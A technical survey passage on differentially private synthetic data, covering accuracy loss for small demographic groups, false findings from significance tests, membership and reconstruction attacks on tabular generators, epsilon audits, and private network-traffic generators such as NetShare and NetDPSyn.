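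The regression effects are less reassuring because they don't converge on the real values as the noise shrinks. At ε = 100, the weekly effect is still 39% too large and the sleep effect 24% too small. A likely reason is that the regression groups rows by student, and AIM has only a handful of rows per student to learn those links from. A researcher could use this release to build a rough stress predictor or look for hypotheses, but would need the real data to estimate the effect of sleep.

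### Small groups lose more

The same noise distorts small counts more than large ones, so tables lose the most accuracy for small groups, whose members also most need protection. *SoK* (2026), a study of attacks that reconstruct people's records from synthetic tables, found that TabDDPM's output exposed outliers 3.4 times as much as typical records. American Indian and Alaska Native people made up 1.1% of the data, and the attack reconstructed their records at a rate of 8.4%, compared with 1.2% for white people. Few synthetic rows share a rare combination of known fields, so each of those rows points to a single person.

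Older methods involve the same trade-off. Cell suppression, which blanks out identifying values, reversed the ranking in that study, to 4.1% for American Indian and Alaska Native people and 29.8% for white people. The ranking reversed because the most heavily suppressed minority records were removed from the release.

*Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro, 2021), the first study of this problem in private synthetic tables, found that generators can distort group sizes in opposite directions. It tested PrivBayes, which builds a chain of noisy marginals, alongside PATE-GAN and a GAN trained with DP-SGD. As ε fell, PrivBayes made small classes larger and large ones smaller (the Robin Hood effect), while PATE-GAN usually did the reverse (the Matthew effect).

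PrivBayes sets negative noisy counts to zero, which raises small counts on average. With Laplace noise of scale 10, a true count of 3 becomes 6.7 on average, while a count of 3,000 stays at 3,000. In PATE-GAN, the teachers see mostly common classes, so they may learn little about rare ones. In a test on images of handwritten digits, Ganev and colleagues cut the number of eights to a tenth of the size of the largest class, and PATE-GAN generated no eights, even without privacy noise. Later audits found that public versions of PATE-GAN leaked more than their stated privacy guarantees allowed, so it is uncertain how much of its behaviour reflects a sound guarantee.

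Making the groups more equal in size did not make their rows more accurate. Classifiers trained on the synthetic data lost more precision on the minority class with PrivBayes too.

Newer measurements distinguish the effect of noise from the limits of the generator. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) uses about 490,000 US census survey records, with roughly ten white people for every Black person. The table shows the percentage of people in the wrong cell, averaged over pairs of columns. "Separate" means that each of the four groups had its own AIM model.

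| AIM model | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, ε = 1 | 2.86 | 3.03 | 8.60 | 8.80 |
| Single, ε = 10 | 1.95 | 2.12 | 8.22 | 8.10 |
| Single, no privacy noise | 3.17 | 3.48 | 12.03 | 11.21 |
| Separate, ε = 1 | 2.57 | 2.82 | 8.12 | 8.51 |
| Separate, ε = 10 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 4.44 | 4.59 |
| Separate, no privacy noise | 1.55 | 1.72 | 2.98 | 3.16 |

At ε = 1, the error was about three times as large for Black people as for white people. Most of that gap was there even without privacy noise, so the noise did not cause it. A single model can capture only some of the relationships in the data, and these tend to be the ones that fit the majority. The noise-free version of AIM is an imperfect baseline, because Andrey and colleagues built it themselves and it did worse than ordinary AIM did at ε = 10. The evidence from MST is clearer, since its error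 for Black men was 16.3% at ε = 1 and 16.0% with no noise.

Noise does widen the gap in other conditions. Andrey and colleagues also built artificial data with six yes-or-no columns whose true relationships they knew. When one group made up 10% of the records, privacy noise favoured the majority. When the groups were equal in size but one had more complicated relationships, AIM served that group worse at ε = 1 but not without noise.

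Fitting a separate model to each group uses little extra privacy budget. The groups don't overlap, like the clusters that Shah and colleagues used, so every model can use 99% of the budget, with 1% left for counting the groups. Separate models nearly halved the error for Black people at ε = 10. They barely helped at ε = 1, because each model had data from fewer people to offset the same noise.

Separate models can even make predictions worse. With AIM at ε = 1, they raised the loss in AUC for Black women from 1.9 to 2.7 points, although at ε = 10 they cut it from 1.3 to 0.8. With MST at ε = 1, they raised the loss for Black men from 8 points to nearly 17. Separate models therefore suit an accurate generator with a fairly loose privacy budget, and a publisher should check their effect on each group.

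### False findings and narrow error bars

An analyst who runs an ordinary significance test on synthetic rows treats them as independent observations of real people. The test accounts for chance in drawing the rows but not for the noise in the model that produced them. Suppose a blood marker is high in exactly half of both treated and untreated patients, but privacy noise shifts the generator's rates to 48% and 52%. With 250 synthetic patients per group, the standard error of the difference is 4.5 points, so a gap of 4 points looks like chance. With 25,000 per group, the standard error falls to 0.45 points, and the same gap looks like overwhelming evidence of a difference, even though the real groups have the same rate.

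Montoya Perez, Movahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Does differentially private synthetic data lead to synthetic discoveries?*, measured how often tests on synthetic data find differences that do not exist. They ran four common tests on the output of five generators, using data on 500 prostate cancer patients, 70,000 people in a cardiovascular dataset, and simulations. A test at the usual 5% level should make this error at most 5% of the time, but in a large share of the experiments the rate was far higher, especially at ε = 1 or below.

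One generator kept false findings within the limit at every privacy budget. It adds 2m/ε imaginary people to each cell of a histogram, where m is the number of synthetic rows wanted, and draws the rows from the result. Both groups receive the same additions, so they tend to look more alike than they are, and real differences can disappear. For 100 synthetic rows at ε = 1, the method adds 200 people to each cell. If the histogram has 20 cells, the 4,000 imaginary patients far outnumber the 500 real ones in the cancer data. The same addition matters much less with 70,000 real people. Montoya Perez and colleagues found that the method needed a large dataset and an ε of at least 5 to detect real differences reasonably often.

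Confidence intervals fail for the same reason as significance tests. *Workload-Preserving Differentially Private Synthetic Data for Causal Inference via Maximum-Entropy Calibration* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) estimated the average effect of a treatment from synthetic tables on four benchmarks. Intervals calculated as if the synthetic rows were real contained the true effect at most 35.2% of the time.

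Their remedy begins with the choice of what to measure. For each treatment group, the publisher releases noisy totals of patients' characteristics and of outcomes broken down by those characteristics, since estimates of the effect depend on these totals. The analysis then uses noise-aware multiple imputation, which works roughly as follows:

1. Work out which true totals could plausibly have produced the noisy ones.
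2. Generate several synthetic datasets that reflect this uncertainty.
3. Estimate the effect in each dataset.
4. Combine the estimates, and widen the interval according to how much they disagree.

At ε = 1 and below, these intervals contained the true effect 99.8% to 100% of the time. They are wider than an ordinary 95% interval needs to be, so they may fail to settle whether a treatment works. When the privacy budget was looser, general-purpose marginals also often gave closer estimates of the effect. The advantage of Asiaee and Aryan's release is that analysts can study the whole population, the treated patients or a subgroup from the same synthetic table without using more of the budget.

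Other remedies suit particular analyses. *Differentially Private Linear Regression and Synthetic Data Generation with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) corrects regression coefficients for the bias that noise introduces and calculates intervals that account for the noise. *Noise-Calibrated Inference from Differentially Private Sufficient Statistics in Exponential Families* (2026) covers standard families of distributions, such as the bell curve. The data publisher releases noisy versions of the few totals that determine the fitted distribution, and analysts can use them to calculate intervals and generate synthetic rows.

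A data holder can also run a private version of the test on the real data instead of making a synthetic table. Montoya Perez and colleagues used such a test as their benchmark because it keeps false findings within the limit and has the best known chance of detecting real differences under differential privacy. But every new test uses more of the privacy budget.

To use noise-aware methods, analysts have to know which statistics the publisher measured and how much noise it added, and they often need the noisy statistics themselves. Publishing this information does not weaken the privacy guarantee if the privacy analysis already covers it, so a publisher that expects people to test hypotheses on its data has good reason to release it alongside the synthetic rows.

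## How far differential privacy reduces attacks on synthetic tables

Differential privacy limits how much any attack could achieve. Its practical benefit also depends on how well real attacks work without it, and their average success against most synthetic tables is modest.

### Attacks on unprotected generators

In *MIA-EPT* (German, Samira and colleagues, 2025), the attacker checks how well the synthetic rows predict a known person's record. To test whether the 89-year-old from K7X was in the hospital data, the attacker trains a model on the synthetic rows and uses it to predict her bill from her other fields. If the generator memorised her record, the prediction should be unusually close to her actual bill of $48,213.67. The attacker repeats this for every column and collects the errors into a profile.

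The attacker needs examples to learn what a member's profile looks like:

1. Train several diffusion models on similar data, keeping track of who was in each training set.
2. Generate a synthetic table from each model.
3. On each synthetic table, train one predictor per column.
4. Record the predictors' errors on known members and non-members.
5. Train a classifier to tell members from non-members by their errors.
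6. Train new predictors on the published table, compute the targets' errors and apply the classifier.

German and colleagues tested the attack on TabDDPM, TabSyn and ClavaDDPM, a diffusion model for linked tables. The highest AUC was 0.599. At a 10% false positive rate, the attack identified at most 22% of members, compared with 10% for guessing. In the MIDST competition it identified 20% and placed second among attacks on linked tables that used only synthetic data.

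A different attack might do better on the same table. Ward and colleagues found that no attack dominated in the benchmark of nine generators and 57 datasets, and that many pairs of attacks disagreed on 20% to 40% of the records when TabSyn generated the data. An attacker can combine attacks by averaging their scores or taking a majority vote. A randomly chosen combination had a higher AUC than a randomly chosen single attack on 90.6% of the synthetic tables. The benchmark compares ranks rather than success rates, so it doesn't show how much a test with one attack underestimates the leakage.

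In *Synth-MIA*, Ward and colleagues ran a set of attacks on synthetic versions of 48 datasets and kept the highest success rate for each. The table gives the averages for most of the generators. ARF uses random forests, and a normalising flow turns random numbers into rows through a series of reversible steps.

| Generator | Best AUC | Members caught at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| RealTabFormer | 0.594 | 22.4% |
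| TabSyn | 0.569 | 18.6% |
| ARF | 0.564 | 17.5% |
| TVAE | 0.551 | 16.6% |
| TabDDPM | 0.548 | 15.6% |
| CTGAN | 0.544 | 15.4% |
| Normalising flow | 0.538 | 14.6% |
| PATE-GAN, ε = 1 | 0.536 | 14.8% |

Picking the best attack after seeing the results inflates these figures. A dataset of 1,000 rows leaves only 100 non-members for the test. If ten attacks guessed independently at random, the best would have an average AUC of about 0.55. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the most the benchmark used, it would still be 0.52. Luck could therefore explain most of the scores at the bottom of the table. The lead of RealTabFormer and TabSyn is more meaningful, because luck should raise the scores for all the generators about equally. These two models also usually produced the most realistic data.

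Ward and colleagues also report that 2% to 5% of training records were perfectly detectable, meaning that an attack caught them without flagging any non-member. But if there were only 100 non-members, the best of ten random guessers would catch about 3% of training records this way.

PATE-GAN, the only generator here with a claimed privacy guarantee, did no better than the normalising flow, which has none. Ward and colleagues conclude that PATE-GAN can fail to preserve privacy. However, they used the Synthcity version, whose code violates the conditions of PATE-GAN's privacy proof, so the result is little evidence of how well a valid ε of 1 would protect the data.

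### Membership attacks on private generators

*SoK*, the 2026 study of reconstruction attacks, includes a membership test that scores each person by the distance to the nearest synthetic row. On 10,000 records from Adult, the test's AUC was 0.96 for cell suppression, which in this study removes people who share their identifying fields with too few others and publishes the rest unchanged. The AUC was 0.82 for rank swapping, which exchanges numerical values between people with similar ones, and 0.77 for TabDDPM.

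The same attack did no better than guessing against MST at either budget tested. Against PrivBayes, PrivSyn, PrivGSD and MWEM-PGM, its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.56 on all three datasets, with budgets as loose as ε = 1000. MWEM-PGM resembles AIM but measures only pairs of columns.

The privacy guarantee can't explain all of these results, since ε = 1000 guarantees practically nothing. A more likely explanation is that the attack is weak. MST draws its rows from fitted counts, so it rarely produces a near-copy of a real person's record for a distance attack to find. Each person's influence is instead spread over the counts.

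*Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-Based Synthetic Data* (2025), an earlier paper by largely the same researchers, examined membership inference against marginal-based generators. According to *SoK*, that paper's attacks on MST and PrivGSD kept improving as ε rose to 1000. An AUC of 0.5 from a distance attack is therefore poor evidence that a marginal-based release is safe at a large ε.

### The NIST reconstruction exercise

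*SoK* grew out of a 2025 exercise in which NIST invited teams to attack protected tables. The data were 10,000 records from the 1940 census of Arizona, with 25 columns. In one version of the task, attackers received the published table and seven facts about each person, such as race, sex, industry and mother tongue. They had to fill in the other 18 columns, which is attribute inference on many fields at once.

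The scoring rewarded correct guesses of rare values. For each value in a column, it takes the share of people with that value whom the attack got right, then averages these shares:

score = (100 / C) × Σ (correct guesses for value v / people with value v)

where C is the number of different values in the column. Suppose 990 of 1,000 patients have asthma and ten have nephropathy. An attack that always guesses asthma is right 99% of the time but scores only 50, because it finds all of one group and none of the other.

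A perfect score, summed over 18 columns, would be 1,800. The *SoK* team's winning entry scored 1,078 against rank swapping and 415 against cell suppression. It scored 338 to 351 against the differentially private generators MST and AIM at ε = 1 and 10, and 343 to 363 against Synthpop, TVAE and ARF, which have no privacy guarantee. On this task, the private generators were barely harder to attack than the ordinary ones. The strongest rival team scored 242 to 248 against every table.

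The researchers then extended the comparison to 14 attacks, 13 ways of protecting a table and five datasets. Their strongest attack, CoBP-RA, trains a random forest on the synthetic rows to guess each hidden column, then adjusts the guesses to make them consistent with each other. If nephropathy patients similar to the target usually have high bills in the synthetic data, a confident guess of nephropathy raises the probability the attack assigns to a high bill.

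The next table gives CoBP-RA's average score over nine hidden columns of Adult. The attacker knew each person's age, sex, race, native country, education and marital status. Always guessing the most common value would score about 10.

| Published table | Score |
|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 53.1 |
| TabDDPM | 40.4 |
| Synthpop | 30.7 |
| TVAE | 27.6 |
| Rank swapping | 26.7 |
| CTGAN | 24.9 |
| ARF | 23.8 |
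| MST, ε = 1000 | 26.1 |
| MST, ε = 10 | 25.7 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 23.5 |
| MST, ε = 0.1 | 16.1 |
| AIM, ε = 1 | 22.4 |

The choice of generator affected the scores much more than the choice of attack. A plain random forest averaged 26.5 over all these tables, compared with 28.2 for CoBP-RA, and combining several attacks did not beat CoBP-RA alone. The random forest also scored higher when the attacker knew more about each person. On a smaller set of hidden columns, its average rose from 12.5 with three known facts to 28.0 with six and 30.7 with ten.

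Lowering ε weakened the attacks mainly below ε = 10. Across the six private generators, raising ε from 0.1 to 10 increased the average score of three attacks by 5.7 to 11.4 points. Raising it from 10 to 1000 changed the score by −0.9 to +3.4 points in the generators tested over that range. *SoK* attributes this plateau to the limited set of relationships that each generator can represent. Once the counts are accurate, removing more noise does little to help a reconstruction attack.

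The average also hides large differences between columns. These are the scores for four hidden columns under MST, averaged over five attacks:

| Hidden column | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 | ε = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (two values) | 59.5 | 58.6 | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| Family relationship | 39.5 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 54.9 |
| Education, as a number | 22.0 | 56.3 | 79.6 | 83.4 |
| Occupation | 8.4 | 11.9 | 13.2 | 12.9 |

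Income was no safer at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 1000. The biggest change was in the numeric education column, which recodes the education level that the attacker already knew. That column accounts for about three-quarters of the rise in the average score between ε = 0.1 and ε = 10. Much of the apparent benefit of a smaller epsilon on the Adult dataset therefore comes from hiding a value the attacker could already work out.

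Preprocessing complicates the comparison with ordinary generators, because the researchers sorted numerical columns into 20 bins before giving them to the private generators. For three hidden columns with many exact values, attacks on MST scored zero at every privacy budget. Binning probably explains much of that, since an attack on binned data can hardly recover an exact value. A generator without differential privacy might gain some of the same protection from binned data.

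Results also varied with the dataset. On 1,000 records from a US health survey with mostly yes-or-no answers, a nearest-neighbour attack scored 75.7 against TabDDPM. Against MST it scored between 42.2 and 44.2 at every privacy budget, about the same as the 42.5 from always guessing the most common answer. TabDDPM was much safer with more data: a random forest scored 75.1 against it with 1,000 records and 47.7 with 100,000. Cell suppression became riskier, with the score rising from 58.6 to 87.1, because more people matched enough others on their identifying fields to stay in the published table.

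### The memorisation gap

To separate memorisation from population patterns, the researchers behind *SoK* ran the same attack on people from the training set and on other people from the same population:

memorisation gap = score on training records − score on unseen records

The researchers measured the gap on five separate samples of 1,000 Adult records, repeating the whole process for each and averaging three types of attack. The attacker knew everything except income, and random guessing would score 50.

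| Published table | Training records | Unseen records | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 92.8 | 72.8 | +20.0 |
| TabDDPM | 86.4 | 72.9 | +13.5 |
| Rank swapping | 81.4 | 68.3 | +13.1 |
| ARF | 65.9 | 63.6 | +2.3 |
| Synthpop | 73.7 | 72.1 | +1.6 |
| CTGAN | 51.2 | 50.7 | +0.5 |
| TVAE | 63.3 | 63.4 | −0.1 |
| PrivGSD, ε = 1 | 56.5 | 54.4 | +2.1 |
| AIM, ε = 1 | 57.0 | 56.6 | +0.4 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 54.9 | 54.7 | +0.2 |
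| MST, ε = 1000 | 59.9 | 58.9 | +1.0 |

PrivBayes, PrivSyn and MWEM-PGM had gaps between −0.1 and +0.8 at both ε = 1 and ε = 1000. Only cell suppression, TabDDPM and rank swapping had gaps clearly larger than chance. Large gaps are expected for cell suppression and rank swapping because they publish edited real records. TabDDPM generates every row from noise, but it revealed about as much about its training records as rank swapping did.

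The small gaps for AIM and MST are consistent with their privacy guarantees but are not evidence that the guarantees caused them. Synthpop, CTGAN, TVAE and ARF, which have no such guarantee, also had small gaps, and MST's gaps stayed small at ε = 1000, where its guarantee provides almost no protection. Fitting a limited set of counts or patterns may be enough to keep the average gap low on this kind of test.

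Differential privacy lowered the attacker's overall score, which was about 55 for MST at ε = 1 and about 73 for Synthpop. The score fell almost equally for people in the data and people outside it, because MST's output contained weaker patterns. For people in the data, the privacy guarantee alone would have allowed a score of up to 83.

A generator can also satisfy differential privacy while preserving patterns in the real data. On 10,000 Adult records, an income classifier trained on AIM's output at ε = 1 had 98% of the F1 score of one trained on real data. Researchers count this as high utility, but an attacker who knows someone's other fields can use the same classifier to guess their income. Differential privacy limits only what a person's own record adds to such a guess, so claims that it stops attribute leakage are too broad.

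With only five samples, the 95% confidence interval for MST's gap at ε = 1000 runs from −4.5 to +6.5 points, so this test of memorisation could miss a moderate effect. Like AUC, the average gap can also hide a few badly exposed people. If an attacker would normally guess income correctly for 60% of people, but the release reveals the incomes of 20 out of 1,000, the gap in plain accuracy is only 0.8 points.

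A small gap between errors on training and unseen records in one dataset may not carry over to another. On California housing data, where every column is numerical, a random forest attack on Synthpop had an error of 0.107 on training records and 0.140 on unseen ones. The difference was almost as large as TabDDPM's, which suggests that Synthpop can memorise numerical records. This evidence is weak because MST showed a roughly similar difference at ε = 0.1, where memorisation should be almost impossible and the attack did worse than guessing the average.

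### Testing a claimed epsilon

An audit uses a successful attack to check a claimed privacy guarantee. Rearranging the cap on an attack's true positive rate (TPR) at a given false positive rate (FPR) gives a lower bound on epsilon:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If the right-hand side is larger than the claimed epsilon, the claim is false. Here is one way to run an audit:

1. Choose a record that is likely to be exposed, such as an outlier.
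2. Run the generator many times with the record in the training data and many times without it.
3. Let the attack decide after each run whether the record was there.
4. Count the correct and false accusations.
5. Allow for chance by using a low estimate of the TPR and a high estimate of the FPR.
6. Calculate the lower bound on epsilon.

Suppose the attack flags the record as training data in 300 of 1,000 training runs that included it and in 20 of 1,000 that did not. These true and false positive rates of 30% and 2% would give ε ≥ 2.7 if δ is negligible. With 95% confidence, the true positive rate is at least 27.2% and the false positive rate at most 3.1%, which lowers the bound to ε ≥ 2.2. If the developer had claimed ε = 1, there would be a bug, a faulty proof or a mistake in the audit.

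Audits like these exposed the excess leakage from the public versions of PATE-GAN. An attack can reveal such a problem even if nobody has found the bug.

Passing an audit proves much less than failing one. In German and colleagues' best result, the attack caught 22% of members at a 10% false positive rate, which corresponds to a lower bound on ε of about 0.8, before allowing for chance. The attack would not have exposed a false claim of ε = 1 for that diffusion model.

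The number of runs also limits what an audit can find. Even if an attack made no mistakes in 1,000 runs with the record and 1,000 without it, this method could prove only that ε is at least 5.6. Disproving a claim of ε = 10 would take about 81,000 runs of each kind. In the benchmark of eight private generators, AIM took 18 minutes to run on the Higgs data, so even 2,000 runs could take 25 days on one machine.

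Auditors also have good reason to use more than one type of attack. *SoK* turned its reconstruction attack into a membership attack by treating well-reconstructed records as likely members. When this attack and the distance attack were run on TabDDPM's output, 3,269 of the 10,000 training records ranked in the more suspicious half under only one of them. The distance attack tended to find ordinary people whose records the generator had nearly copied, while the reconstruction attack found more people with unusual identifying fields and no exact copy in the output.

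Some studies offer much weaker evidence. Before publishing their data on students' sleep and stress, Ghasemizade and colleagues linked the original ring data to the original survey by matching the week, stress score and approximate hours of sleep. They found four matches and used the four matched records in each dataset as targets. For each target, the attacker knew the target's values and a random half of the real data, and could run AIM repeatedly. The attack measured the distance from the target to the nearest synthetic row in runs with and without the target, then chose the threshold that best separated the two sets of runs.

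The attack did about as well as random guessing on six of the eight targets, slightly better on one and worse on the other. Ghasemizade and colleagues conclude that ε = 10 gives effective protection and that ε = 5 is therefore a fairly conservative choice. One attack on eight records at a single budget is weak evidence for those conclusions. Distance attacks also did no better than guessing against MST at the budgets tested in *SoK*, and AIM draws its rows from the same kind of fitted model. The attack also looked for single rows, although a student could have contributed several weekly rows. The case for publishing this dataset depends on AIM's privacy proof and a correct implementation, since the attack test adds very little evidence.

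## Differential privacy in network traffic generators

Private traffic generators use the same two methods as table generators, DP-SGD and noisy marginals, but they mostly protect a single packet or flow rather than a person or device.

### Private training in NetShare

*Practical GAN-based Synthetic IP Header Trace Generation using NetShare* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced NetShare, a GAN that learns each flow as a time series. One discriminator checks complete flows and another checks only the descriptive fields, such as addresses and ports. The differentially private version first trains on a public trace without noise, then fine-tunes on the private trace with DP-SGD. It clips each flow's gradient separately, so the privacy guarantee covers a single flow.

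The private version lost much of its fidelity even with a very loose privacy budget. *NetDPSyn* reports that, in the original results, DP-SGD at ε = 24.24 increased the earth mover's distance to the real data from 0.10 to 0.35.

NetShare's current code no longer supports differential privacy, so Jin and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description and pretrained it on a separate trace. For its tests, *NetDPSyn* instead pretrained NetShare on part of the private trace, which left the flows in that part unprotected.

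### Noisy tables of packet fields

NetDPSyn, which adapts PrivSyn to traffic, treats each packet or flow as a row:

1. Put each field into bins. Ports below 1024 stay separate because they identify common services, and higher ports go into groups of ten. Rare IP addresses go into groups of four neighbouring addresses.
2. Add a column for the time since the previous record with the same endpoints, ports and protocol.
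3. Count the values in each column with Gaussian noise, and merge bins with low noisy counts.
4. Privately choose which pairs of columns to measure.
5. Count the chosen pairs with Gaussian noise.
6. Adjust the counts to agree with each other and with protocol rules. A flow can't have more packets than bytes, for example.
7. Create rows that fit the tables containing an important column, such as the attack label, then edit them to fit all the tables.
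8. Replace each bin with a value from its range and rebuild the timestamps from the time gaps.

Step 5 uses 80% of the privacy budget, and steps 3 and 4 use 10% each. Here are some counts from TON, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected sensors with simulated attacks:

| Destination port | Type of traffic | Real count | Noisy count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | Normal | 74,566 | 74,547.1 |
| 53 | Injection attack | 558 | 554.7 |
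| 80 | Injection attack | 15,364 | 15,396.7 |
| 15600 | Injection attack | 0 | 20.1 |

The noise creates about 20 attacks on a port that had none.

At ε = 2, a decision tree trained on NetDPSyn's output identified the type of traffic in TON with 88.9% accuracy. Accuracy was 98.7% when the tree was trained on real data and 23.5% when it was trained on private NetShare data. The next table shows the accuracy of random forests with looser budgets.

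| Epsilon | NetDPSyn | NetShare |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93.2% | 36.8% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 42.7% |
| 10¹⁰ | 95.7% | 58.0% |

NetShare was still far behind at ε = 10¹⁰, which requires practically no noise, so privacy noise explains less than half of the gap at ε = 4. On another dataset, UGR16, NetDPSyn's accuracy was at least 97.6%, but labelling every flow as harmless would be 99.7% accurate.

NetDPSyn is weaker at reproducing how packets follow one another. *NetDPSyn* ranked several anomaly detectors by their results on real packet traces and again by their results on synthetic ones. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means they are identical, was 0.26 for traffic from a data centre and −0.48 for CAIDA, a trace from an internet backbone link. NetShare did worse on both, but neither generator would help someone choose a detector.

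The time gaps also weaken the privacy proof. NetDPSyn sets its noise assuming that removing one packet changes one count by 1. However, removing a packet also changes the gap recorded for the next packet in the flow, which can move that packet to another cell. One count could then fall by 2 while another rises by 1. For a table that includes the time gap, this would make the μ of Gaussian differential privacy up to √5 (about 2.2) times larger than intended.

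*NetDPSyn* includes only a basic membership test, on classifiers trained with TON data. The attack's accuracy was 64.0% with real training data, 55.9% with synthetic data at ε = 2 and 40.9% at ε = 0.1. If half of the targets were members, 40.9% is worse than guessing, which suggests that the test is unreliable. The paper also acknowledges that a guarantee for each packet might not provide practical protection.

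### A private diffusion model

*Enhancing Privacy-Preserving Network Trace Synthesis Through Latent Diffusion Models* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents DPNetSynDM, a diffusion model intended to improve on NetDPSyn. It sorts the fields into similar bins and turns each bin into a vector of 64 numbers. It runs diffusion on these vectors using a transformer trained with DP-SGD, then converts each generated vector to the nearest bin.

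The table shows the earth mover's distance from the real data, averaged over single columns and pairs. Lower is better. Both private methods have ε = 1.

| Dataset | Diffusion without DP | DPNetSynDM | NetDPSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| TON | 0.021 | 0.130 | 0.029 |
| CIDDS (small business) | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.065 |
| UGR16 (internet provider) | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.027 |
| CAIDA (backbone link) | 0.042 | 0.081 | 0.148 |
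| DC (data centre) | 0.010 | 0.091 | 0.117 |

DPNetSynDM was closer to the real data than NetDPSyn on three of the five datasets, including both packet traces, CAIDA and DC. Its distance from the real data was 1.3 to 9 times that of the version without differential privacy.

DPNetSynDM's privacy guarantee is doubtful because it merges rare bins according to their real frequencies without counting this step against the privacy budget. Yu and colleagues argue that the step is deterministic and uses only totals. But if one packet determines whether an address keeps its own bin, exact totals can leak information, just as column ranges can.

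Yu and colleagues' membership test doesn't support their claim of better privacy either. It estimates how much leaving a record out of training changes what the model reveals about that record. The score was higher with differential privacy than without it on all five datasets, rising from 0.020 to 0.065 on TON. They estimated the scores from a limited number of retrained models, so the increases may be noise. The paper also gives two different scores for NetDPSyn on TON, 0.0068 in the text and 0.0768 in the results table.

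### Attacks on 720 private models

Chu and colleagues tested DP-SGD on three neural generators: NetShare, NetSSM and NetDiffusion. They used six types of traffic, three from computers with different operating systems and three from video-calling apps. For each generator and type of traffic, they trained models on ten different datasets, using ε = 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 4 for each dataset, which gives 720 private models. Each training set contained 2,500 captures, cut to ten packets each.

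The attacker has the model's weights and uses shadow models to train a classifier on a signal from inside the model. This signal is the model's scores for possible next tokens in NetSSM, the noise the network predicts in NetDiffusion, and the discriminator's scores in NetShare.

The next table shows the range of attack precision across the six types of traffic. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Generator | No DP | ε = 4 | ε = 0.1 |
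|---|---|---|---|
| NetSSM | 0.90–0.98 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| NetShare | 0.88–0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.90–0.99 |
| NetDiffusion | 0.49–0.50 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.50–0.51 |

DP-SGD completely stopped this attack on NetSSM. Without it, NetSSM had strongly overfitted, and its loss was far higher on unseen video traffic than on its training data. DP-SGD reduced that difference to close to zero. The attack failed even at ε = 4, but that guarantee alone would allow a balanced accuracy of 98%, so a stronger attack might still find some leakage.

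Differential privacy could not improve NetDiffusion's result because the attack already failed without it. NetDiffusion's training images are mostly one colour, which gives the attack classifier little to learn from. Their average entropy, a measure of variety, was 0.03 bits, compared with 1.61 for images of handwritten digits. Chu and colleagues call the result inconclusive, so it is not evidence that NetDiffusion is safe.

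### Why the NetShare result breaks the cap

At ε = 0.1, no attack on a single record should have a balanced accuracy above 52.5%, but the attack on NetShare reached at least 86% on every type of traffic. On Google Meet traffic, it correctly flagged more than 80% of members and wrongly flagged about 1% of non-members. At that false positive rate, it should have flagged at most about 1.1% of members.

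These figures account for an inconsistency in the published results. If half of the targets are members, the precision, recall and false positive rates for NetShare are inconsistent under the usual definitions. They are consistent if precision and recall are averages over both classes, which makes recall equal to balanced accuracy. The cap does not hold under either definition.

Chu and colleagues blame mode collapse, a common GAN failure in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output. The median variance of the fields in NetShare's private output was 99.46% lower than in the real traffic. They argue that noise can't correct this kind of overfitting. But a valid privacy guarantee limits what a model reveals even if the model has collapsed, so mode collapse can't explain an attack that exceeds that limit.

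A more likely explanation is the way Chu and colleagues trained the private models. They fine-tuned finished NetShare models with DP-SGD for ten more epochs, or passes over the data. The description suggests that these models had already trained on the same captures without noise. If so, the fine-tuned models have no valid privacy guarantee for those captures.

NetShare protects individual flows and the attack targets captures of ten packets, but this mismatch is too small to explain the result. A capture of ten packets can contain at most ten flows, so by group privacy its guarantee is at worst about ε = 1, which caps the attack's balanced accuracy at 73%. Each video capture contained only one flow, so the cap for those captures should be close to 52.5%.

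The attack may also have measured something other than membership. According to the paper, it uses the discriminator's scores for generated samples, labelled by whether the model was using its training data or held-out data. Generated samples are neither members nor non-members of the training set. If the scores came in two batches, the classifier could have learned a difference between the batches. The cap for a single capture does not limit an attack that compares two sets of 2,500 captures.

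Changes in NetShare's loss give some support to this explanation. The gap between its loss on training data and on unseen data fell almost to zero after five epochs of private fine-tuning, but the attack remained just as successful. If the attack had relied on memorised captures, it would probably have become less successful, although a GAN's loss is an imperfect measure of memorisation.

The training procedure alone invalidates the stated epsilon, so these results do not show that differential privacy fails on GANs. A better test would be to pretrain NetShare on unrelated traffic and repeat the attack. If the attack still exceeded the cap set by epsilon, the cause would probably be a flaw in the attack's design or in the implementation of DP-SGD.

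### Fidelity and usefulness

Chu and colleagues also measured how far the distributions of addresses, ports, protocols and flags in the synthetic traffic were from those in the real traffic, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They added NetDPSyn to the three neural generators for this comparison. For NetShare, NetDiffusion and NetDPSyn, the average distance changed by less than 0.05 across the privacy budgets, but it was always between 0.68 and 0.79, so there was little fidelity for noise to reduce. NetSSM's distance varied more with the budget, from 0.48 to 0.75 on the operating system data.

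They then trained classifiers to recognise a computer's operating system from ten packets. A classifier trained on real traffic was always right. Classifiers trained on NetSSM's output were also always right at every privacy budget, even though its Mac traffic at ε = 0.1 came from an average of 35 addresses and the real Mac traffic came from one. Classifiers trained on NetDPSyn's output were right 75% to 77% of the time, and those trained on NetDiffusion's output were right 33% of the time, the same as guessing.

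NetShare's output became more useful with differential privacy. The F1 score for recognising Windows rose from 0.13 to 1.00 at every privacy budget, and the score for Ubuntu rose from 0.51 to 0.67. The score for Mac was zero with and without noise.

Identifying the operating system was easy, because the TTL field alone separates Windows from the other two. Identifying the video-calling app was harder, and a classifier trained on real traffic was right only 76% of the time. Classifiers trained on output from NetSSM, NetShare or NetDPSyn did little or no better than guessing. NetDiffusion did best of the generators, with 46% accuracy at ε = 0.5.

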